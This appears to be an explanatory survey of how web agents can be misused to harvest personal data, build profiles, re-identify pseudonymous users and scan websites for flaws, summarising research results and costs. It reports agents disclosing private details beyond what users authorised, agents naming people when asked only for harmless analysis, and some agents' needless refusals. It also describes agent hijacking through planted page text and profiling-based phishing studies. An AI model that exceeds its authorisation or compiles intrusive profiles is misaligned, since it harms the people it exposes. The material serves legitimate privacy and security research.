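# Misuse of AI agents to collect personal data and to scan websites for vulnerabilities

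## Web agents, personal data and vulnerability scans

A web agent is a language model that uses tools such as search and a browser to take many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. People use web agents to book travel, return purchases and fill in job applications. The same abilities let users delegate collecting information on the web about a particular person and probing websites for security flaws, tasks that used to take patience or training. Recruiters, journalists and security teams do this work every day for good reasons, but stalkers, fraudsters and intruders also do it, and their requests to an agent can look almost identical.

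### The agent loop

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents as working in a cycle of observing, planning and acting. The agent's software captures the state of the browser as a screenshot, as the page's underlying code, or as the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and labels that browsers also supply to screen readers. It sends this observation to the language model with the user's instruction, and the model chooses the next action, such as clicking, scrolling, typing or opening a new address. Browser-automation software carries out the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. According to *Investigating the Impact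 of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the cycle ends when the agent judges that it has met the user's objective.

The model keeps no memory of its own between steps of this loop, so the software appends each observation to a working context that the model reads when it plans. An agent that has visited ten pages about someone can therefore have the contents of all ten in its context at once, including information that nobody asked it to look for. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots sees roughly what a person would see, while one working from the page's code may also take in hidden or off-screen text. Some products open a fresh browser, while others run as an extension inside the user's existing session, where they may be able to reach accounts that the user has logged into.

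A chatbot, by contrast, answers in text. It may search the web and summarise pages, but it does not operate them. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns* draws the line there, excluding any system that can read the web but cannot click or type. That line suits a study of deceptive page design, but it is probably too strict for a study of data collection, because a system can describe a person quite thoroughly by running forty searches and writing up the results. The looser definition, which counts search as a tool, fits the subject better.

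Web agents also differ from scrapers, which are programs that copy content from websites automatically. A scraper typically follows a routine written in advance, which specifies the pages to fetch and the position of the text to copy. The routine may break if the site changes its layout. A web agent takes its goal in ordinary language and can work on an unfamiliar site without being configured for it. Scrapers are cheaper and more predictable for copying a million similar pages, since the language model behind an agent may act differently on two runs of the same task. Agents are better suited to a few dozen otherwise unrelated pages that mention the same person.

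Web agents also appear to browse in distinctive ways. Kang and colleagues built a website that logged every visit, and sent it six web agents, human users and three traditional crawlers, which are programs that move through sites and collect their pages. A simple classifier told all of them apart with 100% accuracy, using the timing of requests, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page. The test covered only one site and five staged scenarios, and an agent might be harder to identify if its operator tried to disguise it.

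### Personal data and the problem of combination

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Commission had proposed updating this definition as part of a simplification of digital rules, but in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing one in their negotiating position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Personally identifiable information (PII) is the narrower set of personal data that identifies a person directly, such as a name, an email address or a phone number.

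An example shows the gap between the two. Joan Pettifer, an invented person, teaches the cello in a town of 20,000 people. Her music school lists her name and work email address on its website. This is PII, but it is fairly harmless, since the school wants parents to write to her. On a running forum, someone using a nickname mentions the same town, a job teaching the cello and a recent heart operation. The post contains no PII. A third page lists Joan Pettifer among the finishers of a local race.

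Suppose the town has three cello teachers and 300 regular runners. The forum post narrows the author down from 20,000 people to three. The race results then single out Joan, unless one of the other two teachers also runs. If runners are spread evenly through the town, each of those two has a 1.5% chance of being a runner, so the chance that neither runs is 0.985 × 0.985, or about 97%. Anyone who reads the three public pages together can be nearly sure that Joan Pettifer has had a heart operation, which no single page revealed.

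Re-identification is working out who wrote or is described in a text from which the name has been removed. Profiling is combining facts about one person from several sources into a single description. The two often go together, as they do here, where linking the forum post to Joan puts a name to the post and adds a medical history to the description of her.

Whether the forum post was personal data before anybody connected it to Joan depends on whether she was "identifiable", which European law ties to the effort needed to identify her. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a Council working paper, restates the position of the EU's Court of Justice that a means of identification falls outside the test if the risk is insignificant in reality, for example because identification would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. If an agent can do a week's reading in a few unattended minutes,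 a text that was anonymous for practical purposes may stop being so, even if the text itself is unchanged. The Court has not ruled on this, but the inference from its test suggests why agents matter even when they find only what a determined human could have found.

### From a vulnerability to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do something the owner did not intend. Besides programming mistakes, CERT/CC's page *Vulnerability* lists configuration choices, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as causes. The definitions under *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also cover weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. The consequences of a vulnerability range from a stranger reading someone's private data to physical injury.

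According to an overview of the term by the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability causes harm only if someone is capable of exploiting it and has a way to reach it. There are several steps between the flaw and the harm. To illustrate them, suppose again that Joan runs a music school, and that it takes bookings through old web software.

A vulnerability scan systematically probes a system for vulnerabilities without using them. A scan of the school's site might show that its booking software is a version with a known flaw. This could be a false alarm, because the school may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number. A proof of concept is a limited demonstration that the flaw is real, such as retrieving a dummy record that visitors should not be able to see. An exploit uses the flaw to gain access, take data or cause damage, for example by copying the list of pupils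 and their parents' addresses.

Each step makes the next one easier, and security researchers take this into account when they publish. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes limited disclosure, in which the finder announces a flaw but withholds the proof-of-concept code to give the maker time to develop and distribute a fix before attackers develop an exploit.

Automated scanning is much older than language models. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains how conventional scanners work. An infrastructure scanner looks for services reachable over a network, collects details such as the software's maker and version, and compares them with a list of products with known flaws. A web application scanner works more like a very fast browser, sending requests designed to trigger responses that reveal a flaw. Either may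 run hundreds or thousands of checks far more quickly than a person could. Both are limited by a lack of context about the site. A scanner that cannot accept details such as a login page and credentials is unlikely to cover a complex site well, and a badly tuned one may fill a database with junk by submitting the same form repeatedly.

A penetration test goes further than a scan. The testers attack the system to learn how far an intruder could get, and often combine several small flaws to gain more access than any one of them would give. NIST's definitions of penetration testing include real attacks on real systems with the tools that attackers use. Authorisation separates such a test from a crime. The owner gives permission to test the system and sets limits, known as the scope, on what the testers may touch. The UK government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, tells departments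 to agree in advance when an outside test will happen, whether it covers staff as well as machines, and whether any supplier whose systems are involved has consented. The testers must stop at once if they disrupt the service.

Depth and permission are separate matters, though people often run them together. A scan can be unauthorised, and a full attack can be authorised.

Web agents make scanning harder to distinguish from testing. The NCSC's guidance, which describes conventional scanners, leaves complicated security problems to human testers on the grounds that automated scanning cannot match their breadth or depth. A web agent can read an unfamiliar site, work out what a form is for and change its approach after a failed attempt. The Frontier Model Forum points to research that applies agents to real-world penetration testing. A conventional scanner stops when it runs out of checks, whereas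 an agent that finds a flaw may be able to go on to exploit it. Whether an agent only scans therefore depends on its instructions, its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

### Who intends the harm

OpenAI released Operator, an early web agent, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a hostile website.

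Misuse is harm that the user intends. For example, someone might ask an agent to find a former partner's address or a way into a company's customer records. The main safeguard inside the model is its refusal to carry out such requests. In OpenAI's tests, Operator met the safety standard on every attempted search for sensitive personal data, though OpenAI cautioned that a perfect test score does not guarantee the same performance in real use.

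Web agents can also cause harm by mistake. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

In agent hijacking, an outside attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which generally combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. The problem persists. TechRepublic reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks through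 chat but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

Some cases fall between these categories. Cheong and colleagues studied how agents handle web forms that ask for information the user has not supplied. Many agents found it in sources the user had not authorised, then also submitted other private details, some about relatives or travelling companions. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37% across six models. The site's operator wants the data, as a hijacker would, but plants no hidden instructions. The agent exceeds its authorisation while trying to finish the task it was given.

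This section is mainly about misuse, which needs different remedies from error and hijacking. Operator asks for confirmation before important actions, which cut the risk from its mistakes by roughly 90%, but this would not stop a stalker, who would simply confirm. An agent that errs or is hijacked acts against the user's wishes, whereas a misused agent may do exactly what the user wants and harm someone who has no part in the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly treats attackers who use agents as a separate problem from the security of agents in benign use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists cyberattacks under malicious use and unreliable systems under malfunctions.

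### Why the two tasks belong together

Looking up a person and scanning a website pose much the same problem for anyone deciding what an agent should agree to do, although the two tasks require different knowledge and different research communities tend to study them.

Collecting personal data and scanning websites for vulnerabilities are both ordinary work when the right people permit them. The NCSC advises organisations to scan their own infrastructure at least once a month, and notes that many attackers use similar tools. An employer may check an applicant's public record with the applicant's consent, and a cautious person may want to know what strangers can find out about them. Both tasks produce many dual-use requests, which serve a defender and an attacker equally well. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about cybersecurity in general,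 arguing that the planning and analysis that help an agent defend a system also help it attack one. Blanket caution can lead an agent to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially careful, and on the company's standard test it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

Both tasks also start from public pages. The early steps are searching, reading and following links, the same steps agents take in ordinary tasks. An agent can do all of this without using a stolen password or bypassing access controls, so a safeguard that responds only to obviously illegal actions may not trigger until most of the work is finished.

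The output of either task can be used in a later attack. An intruder can use a list of flaws to decide where to begin, which is presumably one reason why the UK government tells its departments to handle test reports as sensitive documents. A profile of a user can also help an attacker get into an account. In the same guidance, the government warns of a case in which someone gets a contact centre to change the email address on a user's account and then resets the password. The attacker gets in by using information about the user, while the software works as designed. An attack can also yield personal data, as when an intruder exploits the music school's booking system and obtains the names and addresses of children.

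The tasks differ in who can give permission. A website's owner can authorise a test and set its scope, and may notice an unauthorised scan in the server's logs. Joan Pettifer controls only some of the pages that mention her, and she has no log of who has read them all.

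## Collecting personal data with an agent

Web pages list some personal data outright, such as a work email address on a staff list, a phone number in a club newsletter, or an office number on a CV. Collecting this data means finding the right page and copying the details, and web agents make both steps easier.

Suppose someone wants the phone numbers of the cello teachers at fifty music schools. A scraper could need a separate routine for each site, whereas an agent can work from a single instruction. If the front page has no number, the agent follows a link to the staff page, and it stops once it finds the number or concludes that the school does not publish one. Deciding when to stop takes some judgement, because the number may be one click away but every further search adds to the cost.

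### Reading a page that is already to hand

The copying step is easier to test, since researchers can give a model a page and compare its answer with the truth. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested ten language models and several older tools, including pattern matching, keyword search and software that recognises names of people and places. They had GPT-4 write 100 web pages about invented people, and added court cases and real pages about celebrities, nineteenth-century physicians and computer science professors. GPT-4 extracted every email address and 98% of phone numbers from the invented pages, though it may have had an advantage because it had written them. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, extracted 65% of the email addresses and 95% of the phone numbers. The models did worse on work history, education, affiliation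 and occupation, which people describe in many different ways, but they still beat the older tools in almost every comparison.

Small, cheap models can now do this too. *PIIGuard* (Liu, Zha and Chen, 2026) used invented news pages that each included a reporter's name, phone number, email address and postal address. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 were given the code of 100 such pages and asked for the contact details, and both supplied all four for every page. When they had to open the pages with their own browsing tools, GPT-5.4-nano left out 5.5% of the details and Claude Haiku 4.5 left out 15.5%, possibly because the tools cut off or dropped parts of the page.

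In that study, Liu, Zha and Chen looked for a defence that a page's owner could use without help from an AI company. They hid text in the page that steered the model away from repeating the contact details, a protective use of agent hijacking. The hidden text protected at least 97% of the details when the model received the page directly. When a second model cleaned the page first, text in the best position protected between 61.5% and 86%, depending on the cleaning instructions. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested earlier forms of the defence against an agent that processes pages in several stages, and they had almost no effect. Page owners probably should not rely on this defence.

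### The KAIST experiment

In *When LLMs Go Online* (2024), Kim, Song and colleagues at KAIST, a university in South Korea, tested the whole task of collecting personal data, including finding the right pages. They published the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have overtaken these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it separates what a model can supply without tools from what it can find with them.

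There were three set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools and could draw only on its training. In the second, it could search the web but saw only the short extracts that a search engine returns. In the third, it could also open pages and follow links. Nobody guided the agents between the first instruction and the final answer.

The targets were computer science professors at the top ten universities in the QS World University Rankings. Given only a university's name, each set-up had to list the professors and then look up each one's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page. Together with names, these made five kinds of PII. To include people with less of a public presence, Kim and colleagues also had the agents collect the same details about students in the laboratories of 50 professors, chosen at random from those whose web pages the agents had found.

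Six human annotators checked the answers against what they could find online. For everything except names, the researchers asked the model each question five times and counted a success if at least one answer was right.

Gemini refused the task with or without tools. The other two models did best when they could navigate:

| Agent with search and navigation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
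| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address found | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address found | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page found | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number found | 71.4% | 62.4% |

The percentages are shares of the professors whom the agent had correctly named. One of the study's best-known numbers, 95.9%, is easy to misread. The abstract calls it the agents' highest "precision", which would ordinarily mean the share of their answers that were correct. It is actually the share of GPT-4o's 570 professors for whom at least one answer in five gave the right email address. This is a generous test, because five independent attempts with a success rate of only 47% each would produce about the same result (1 − 0.53⁵ ≈ 0.96). The real rate for a single attempt was presumably much higher, since attempts to read the same page tend to succeed or fail together, but the study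 does not report it.

The other number, 535.6, is the most PII items that any agent retrieved correctly. It is Claude's average across the five kinds of PII, for a total of 2,678 correct items.

The lists of names were also incomplete. Without tools, Claude produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. There were therefore at least 795 professors to find, and the navigating agent's 612 covered at most 77% of them. The agent's list was shorter but far more accurate, and it is not obvious which list is better for someone who wants to contact everyone on it.

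The search-only agent did poorly on phone numbers and office addresses because the extracts often mixed up the details of several professors from one staff page. It also did badly on students' names, and the model without tools invented many of them. Only the navigating agents handled the student group well, and Claude's list of student names scored above 0.9 on both precision and recall (the share of the real students that it found). However, Claude returned no student list for 10% of the professors' sites. It followed only links whose labels clearly referred to students, whereas GPT-4o also tried links that might lead to them.

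Kim and colleagues measured an average of 9.1 seconds and 2.2 cents to collect one person's details with the search-only agent. The accuracy scores in the table came from a different agent, although people quote both sets of figures from this study. An agent that opens whole pages has far more text to process and must cost more. The 2.2 cents also appears to cover a single attempt, in which case five attempts would take about 45 seconds and cost 11 cents, which is still very little money.

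### Using what the agent finds

The other two experiments tested whether an agent could use personal data as well as collect it. In the first, the agents wrote social media posts in the names of 50 of the professors. They received only the professor's name, the university and a claim to promote. One claim was a recommendation to do research on AI. The other was that language models are highly secure against misuse, which few computer scientists would say.

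A panel of three language models with web search voted on whether the professor had written each post. For the recommendation, the panel accepted as genuine 93.9% of the posts GPT-4o wrote with search and navigation and 75.5% of those it wrote without tools. For the claim about security, it accepted 73.5% and 40.8%. The tools made the largest difference for Claude's posts on security, of which the panel accepted 69.4% with navigation and 6.1% without.

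Human reviewers read 270 of the posts and agreed with the panel more than 90% of the time. This gives some support for using language models as judges, though the reviewers followed the same instructions as the panel and were not the professors' colleagues or friends. The researchers could not get real posts by the professors on the same claims, so nobody knows how often the panel would have accepted real ones. The experiment gives good evidence that web access makes an imitation more convincing, but weaker evidence that the imitation would deceive people who know the victim.

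The last experiment concerned spear phishing, the sending of a deceptive message tailored to one recipient, usually to get them to open a link or give up a password. Kim and colleagues recruited 60 people, 55% of them academic researchers and the rest professionals in other fields. Given only a participant's email address, the models wrote seven messages to that person. The agents could search but not navigate, because navigation had made little difference in pilot tests. Participants then said in a survey what they would do if each message arrived in their inbox.

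| Message | Web search | Would click the link |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, general purpose | no | 13 of 60 (21.67%) |
| Claude, general purpose | yes | 16 of 60 (26.67%) |
| GPT-4o, general purpose | no | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| GPT-4o, general purpose | yes | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Claude, asks for login details | yes | 20 of 60 (33.33%) |
| GPT-4o, asks for login details | yes | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude, sender from another organisation | yes | 28 of 60 (46.67%) |

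In the study by Kim and colleagues, 46.67% of participants said they would click on the most successful of the seven messages. In the abstract, they write that agents "boosted click rate" by that amount, but the figure does not measure an increase. The first four rows show the effect of web search. With it, three more people said they would click on Claude's message and six more on GPT-4o's. With 60 participants, a difference of three could easily be chance. Nobody tested the most successful message without web search, so it is unknown how much the search contributed to its success.

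Answering a survey also differs from reading real email. The participants knew that a language model had looked them up, which may have made them suspicious, but clicking in a questionnaire carries no risk, which may have made them careless. The survey included no genuine emails for comparison. These limitations do not easily explain why about 13% of participants said they would click on a link in the search-assisted general messages despite being unsure of the message or suspecting it was phishing. Personal details may have made the messages interesting even to people who doubted them.

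### What newer agents add

*Beyond "[at]"* is the closest recent counterpart to the KAIST collection experiment and also concerns computer scientists. Huang, Li and Liu (2026) looked for the email addresses of scholars listed in CSRankings, a public directory of the field. They could reach 19,517 home pages and found addresses for 17,712 scholars, or 90.8%. Independent annotators checked 143 pages, and their readings matched the results about 94% of the time.

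Their system tried the cheapest method first. Fixed rules ran on every page, language models (mainly Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3) read the pages where the rules found no clear answer, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 explored the sites where both had failed. The rules accounted for 75.3% of the scholars with an address, the language models for 14.6% and the agent for 10.1%. The agent received only the 3,573 hardest cases and found an address for half of them.

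The tasks differ too much to compare the 90.8% with the KAIST agents' 95.9%. Huang and colleagues started with the URL of each home page and looked for only one kind of PII. They also counted a scholar who published no address as a miss. Their agent ran no general web searches and did not try to get past access controls. The team also excluded sites whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away, so someone who ignored these limits might find more.

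One set of rules, with no site-by-site programming, recovered three quarters of these addresses and went through more than 32,000 records in about half an hour on four processor cores. This complicates the argument by Kim and colleagues that older tools need considerable labour to adapt them to each target site. Email addresses have a recognisable format, and even the common ways of disguising them follow patterns, but office addresses and job descriptions have no fixed format. About one scholar in six also published an email address only on a page or document other than the listed home page. Agents seem to matter most for facts without a fixed format and for pages that nobody has listed.

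Scholars are also unusually easy to find, since they want strangers to write to them and their employers publish directories. Other people can be much harder to find. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) sought to survey the owners of 1,494 AI agents, each linked to an account on the social network X. A simple program that respected requests not to crawl searched the websites that owners had linked and found usable email addresses for 58 owners, or about 4%. A web agent might have found more, but it can only collect information that someone has published.

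### The argument from cost

Much of the concern about these results rests on an economic argument. The labour involved used to limit how much personal data anyone could collect. Agents remove that labour, so people who were once not worth the effort become worthwhile targets.

The first premise, that labour limited collection, holds only for some kinds of collection. Kim and colleagues themselves cite reports of criminals scraping 600 million LinkedIn profiles, and of Facebook suing a man who had scraped the data of 178 million users. Labour hardly limited collection from a single site with millions of pages in one layout, but it did limit research into one person across unrelated pages. Chen and colleagues timed human analysts who started from a researcher's name and affiliation. The analysts needed a little over 18 minutes per person to find about 15 facts.

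The agent that Chen and colleagues built took about 5 minutes per person with GPT-4o and found about 70 facts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 96 facts for less than $3 but took 21 minutes, which is longer than the human analysts took. Running time matters less for an agent because it can work unattended and its operator can run a hundred at once. The agent also saved time beyond academics. In a second test, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, it took about 6 minutes per person.

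Somebody may still have to check the results. The GPT-4o and Gemini versions got between 7% and 8% of the facts wrong, while the human analysts made no errors. Checking took so much work that Chen and colleagues kept their main experiment to 30 people. Whether an attacker needs to check depends on the plan. A fraudster who emails thousands of people loses almost nothing when a few messages bounce, but someone looking for a particular person's home needs the right address.

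A person is a worthwhile target for a profit-seeking attacker if the expected gain exceeds the cost of collecting and using the data. Suppose a fraud succeeds with one target in a thousand and brings in $500 each time, so that each target is worth 50 cents on average. Eighteen minutes of human research at $20 an hour costs $6, so the fraud loses money. It also loses money if an agent compiles a detailed profile for $3. If the agent collects only basic contact details for 11 cents, the fraud is profitable as long as everything else costs less than 39 cents a person. The KAIST agents wrote a phishing email for under 4 cents, so the next step may be cheap as well. In this example, agents make it profitable to send everyone a short, slightly personal message, but in-depth research remains unprofitable except for the richest targets. That research may become profitable for more targets, because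 the price of a given level of ability tends to fall.

The success rate may fall as attackers work down the list, because they reach people with less information online. In the KAIST survey, up to 40.7% of participants outside academia said that nothing in a search-assisted message matched their real details, compared with at most 12.1% of academics. Each additional target costs about as much as the last and probably yields less, which puts some limit on how far the attacks would spread. None of these studies observed real attackers, so any estimate of that limit is a guess.

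The argument also depends on the attacker wanting money. An abusive former partner has only one target, and finding that person was always worth the effort to them. An agent removes the need for patience and skill, so more abusive former partners could probably carry out such a search, though each would still pursue the same person.

### Whether data brokers have already done the damage

Data brokers gather personal data and sell it. If anyone can already buy a person's phone number and address, an agent that finds the same details seems to add little. Kim and colleagues mention that attackers can also buy email addresses on the dark web and through Telegram channels.

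The objection is strong for bulk contact details. It applies especially to the KAIST collection experiment, in which the agents gathered work details that universities publish on purpose. A fraudster who needs a million email addresses would probably do better to buy them than to collect them with agents.

A data broker sells what it has already collected, in the categories it has chosen. An agent can answer questions that brokers didn't anticipate, such as which of a town's cello teachers ran in last month's race. It can also read a page published that morning and look for people whom no broker lists. Someone who uses an agent also avoids dealing with a seller, who might ask what the data is for, refuse the sale or keep a record of it. The company that runs the model can provide some of these checks through refusals and monitoring, but nobody provides them when a person runs an open model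 on their own computer.

A source of personal data can be harmful even if the same data is already available elsewhere. Huang and colleagues worked only with addresses that scholars had put online themselves, but still withheld both the collected list and the program that produced it. They reasoned that a ready-made collection would make bulk harvesting easier and would expose the scholars' data outside the setting where the scholars had chosen to publish it.

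## Inferring and combining facts about a person

The simplest way for an agent to describe someone is to copy stated facts, such as a phone number from a staff page. It can also infer facts that no page states, such as a person's age, their weekly routine or the name behind a nickname. Chen and colleagues, whose profiling agent collected more facts than human analysts did, sort personal facts into three levels by how much reasoning it takes to reach them.

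The top level consists of facts written explicitly on a page. For example, Joan Pettifer's music school publishes her name and email address, so anyone who looks for her can read them.

The next level down consists of facts that can be inferred from the context of a single text. For example, a teacher named Joan might tell the school newsletter that she started teaching straight after music college, in the autumn the Berlin Wall fell. She gives no age, but most people leave music college at about 22, so she would be about 59 in 2026.

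The deepest level consists of facts that someone can infer only by combining sources. The school's timetable shows Joan teaching until seven on Thursdays. Her running club posts photographs of its Thursday evening session, and her husband's choir rehearses at the same time. Each organisation published its page for a good reason, but together the pages suggest that the Pettifers' house is empty every Thursday evening.

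The boundaries between these levels are less clear than this suggests. Working out Joan's age also requires knowing when the Berlin Wall fell and how old graduates usually are, which a language model has learned in training. The levels are still useful because removing names and phone numbers deals only with the top one.

The deepest level is an example of what privacy researchers call the mosaic effect, in which small pieces of information reveal more together than separately. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) credits the idea to a 2005 article by Pozen. Chen and colleagues profiled one volunteer who kept a social media account about a hobby, with posts from cafés and restaurants in two cities. The agent used these posts to infer the volunteer's weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, since no single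 post revealed any of it.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. The researchers' agent found signs that a volunteer's current relationship might have begun in 2017, although the previous one had lasted until 2019. The volunteer confirmed an "infidelity I thought was well hidden".

People seem to find combined facts more invasive than facts inferred from one text. Chen and colleagues found this when they asked 60 people to rate six scenarios, including dating, work and online gaming. The participants disagreed widely about whether a stranger invades someone's privacy at all by looking into public information.

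### How harmless facts add up

Facts that nobody would mind revealing can still narrow down who someone is. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of the US population. A rough calculation shows why so many people are unique: about 40,000 postcodes, 29,000 possible birth dates and two genders give 2.3 billion combinations for about 280 million people, or 0.12 people per combination. If people were spread evenly, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be e^−0.12, or about 89%.

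This multiplication works only when the facts are fairly independent. Learning that a cello teacher plays in a string quartet rules out few candidates, while learning that she keeps bees rules out most of them.

Lermen and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the 2024 posts of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from the site's largest film forum and one from five smaller ones. Language models then tried to match each user's two profiles using only what the user had said about films. The table gives the share of users matched correctly when the researchers set the system so that 90% of the matches it proposed were right.

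| Films mentioned in both halves | Users | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

The people in the bottom row had probably also written more about each film, so the number of films may not explain the whole difference. Even so, ten remarks that few people would think of as personal data, such as recommending a horror film, were enough to link almost half of these users.

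In 2006, Netflix released a large set of film ratings with customers' names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could link a customer to a public profile on the film site IMDb. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents the version of this data with the fewest clues. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

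When the data is in a table, an agent improves on a method that already worked fairly well. The gain is far larger with ordinary prose, which older methods could barely use. Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes linked a record to a named person when the user had asked only for a harmless analysis. That would be a model's mistake rather than misuse, but it still exposes the person.

### Profiles of people who agreed to it

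For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues chose 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent by email. Each system started with a name and an affiliation. The researchers compared language models with and without web search, commercial "deep research" products that search at length before writing a report, their own agent running on several models, and three doctoral students in computer science. Annotators then checked every fact by hand. A selection of the results shows how much depended on the set-up:

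| Set-up | Refused | Facts per person | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 10% | 3.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, search | 0% | 7.6 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3, deep research | 16.7% | 19.2 | 78.2% |
| Own agent, GPT-4o | 30% | 70.3 | 92.4% |
| Own agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 95.9 | 93.1% |
| Own agent, GPT-4.1 | 3.3% | 100.7 | 79.2% |
| Doctoral students | – | 15.4 | 100% |

Without search, the models could provide almost no information about these people, so the agent's findings came from the web rather than from training data. The agent was also the only automated system that regularly found photographs of the right person. With Gemini, it found them for 83% of the targets, compared with 40% for the students.

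Refusals followed no obvious principle. Without search, when the models had little to reveal, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests and Qwen3 Coder refused 97%. Every model that the researchers tested with ordinary web search complied every time. Gemini's deep research product refused all 30 requests, but the same model refused only one in 30 when it ran inside the researchers' agent. A product's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how its underlying model will behave elsewhere.

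Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. No single row of the main experiment clearly shows all three, because the cost figure is for the Gemini version, which was slower. The GPT-4o version was fast enough and used roughly 40% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), so it probably also cost under $3, but it refused nearly a third of the time.

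At 93% accuracy, about seven of the 96 statements in a profile of a real person are false. The GPT-4.1 version made about 21 false statements.

The agent also found the most information on the subjects people consider least sensitive. It most often found accomplishments and traces of online activity, and survey respondents rated the sensitivity of accomplishments at 3.1 out of 7. They rated health and finances at 7.0, and the agent found hardly anything about either. They rated home and current location at 6.9, but the agent did reach some conclusions about these by combining sources.

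An unusual amount of information is available about academics, so Chen and colleagues describe their figures for this group as a probable upper bound. In their second test, the agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person for 30 volunteers of varied backgrounds, compared with about 101 per academic. The volunteers checked the facts about themselves and confirmed 92% of them. Accuracy was higher than for the academics, perhaps because people can confirm things about themselves that an outside annotator cannot.

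The volunteers also compared job adverts, product suggestions and headlines that a model had written, some using their full profiles and others using less information or none. They preferred the ones based on the full profile 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the comparison.

Another weakness is that doctoral students are not trained investigators. Paleka and colleagues (December 2026) compared their agent with professionals. It matched them on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the costs as $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the professionals. A full dossier averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100, far more than Chen and colleagues' profiles. The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people, and the 89 who read theirs to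 the end rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce such a dossier, though few of them can have had much basis for the estimate.

### From an account to a name

Profiling starts with a name, while re-identification often means finding the person behind an account that uses a nickname. Researchers who study re-identification need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of who each person is, which anonymous people do not provide.

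Lermen and colleagues got around this problem in two ways, both of which let them check every answer without exposing anyone who had tried to stay hidden. They collected accounts whose owners had openly linked them to their real identities, then had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They also split each user's history in half and tested whether a system could match the halves.

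The most realistic test used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An agent with web access received a description of each user with identifying details removed, and had to name the person or abstain. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

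It did less well on Reddit. Among 25 users of academic forums, it named 13 correctly and five incorrectly. Among 36 people who had discussed their careers in software, it found only nine and made one mistake. With the direct identifiers removed, many of those posts contained nothing to distinguish one software engineer from another.

An agent searching the open web does not face a fixed list of suspects, so Lermen and colleagues built a second system to measure how difficulty grows with the number of candidates. This system started with a LinkedIn profile and had to pick out the same person's Hacker News account. With the system set to be right in 90% of its answers, recall fell slowly as the pool grew:

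| Candidate accounts | Correctly matched |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% |

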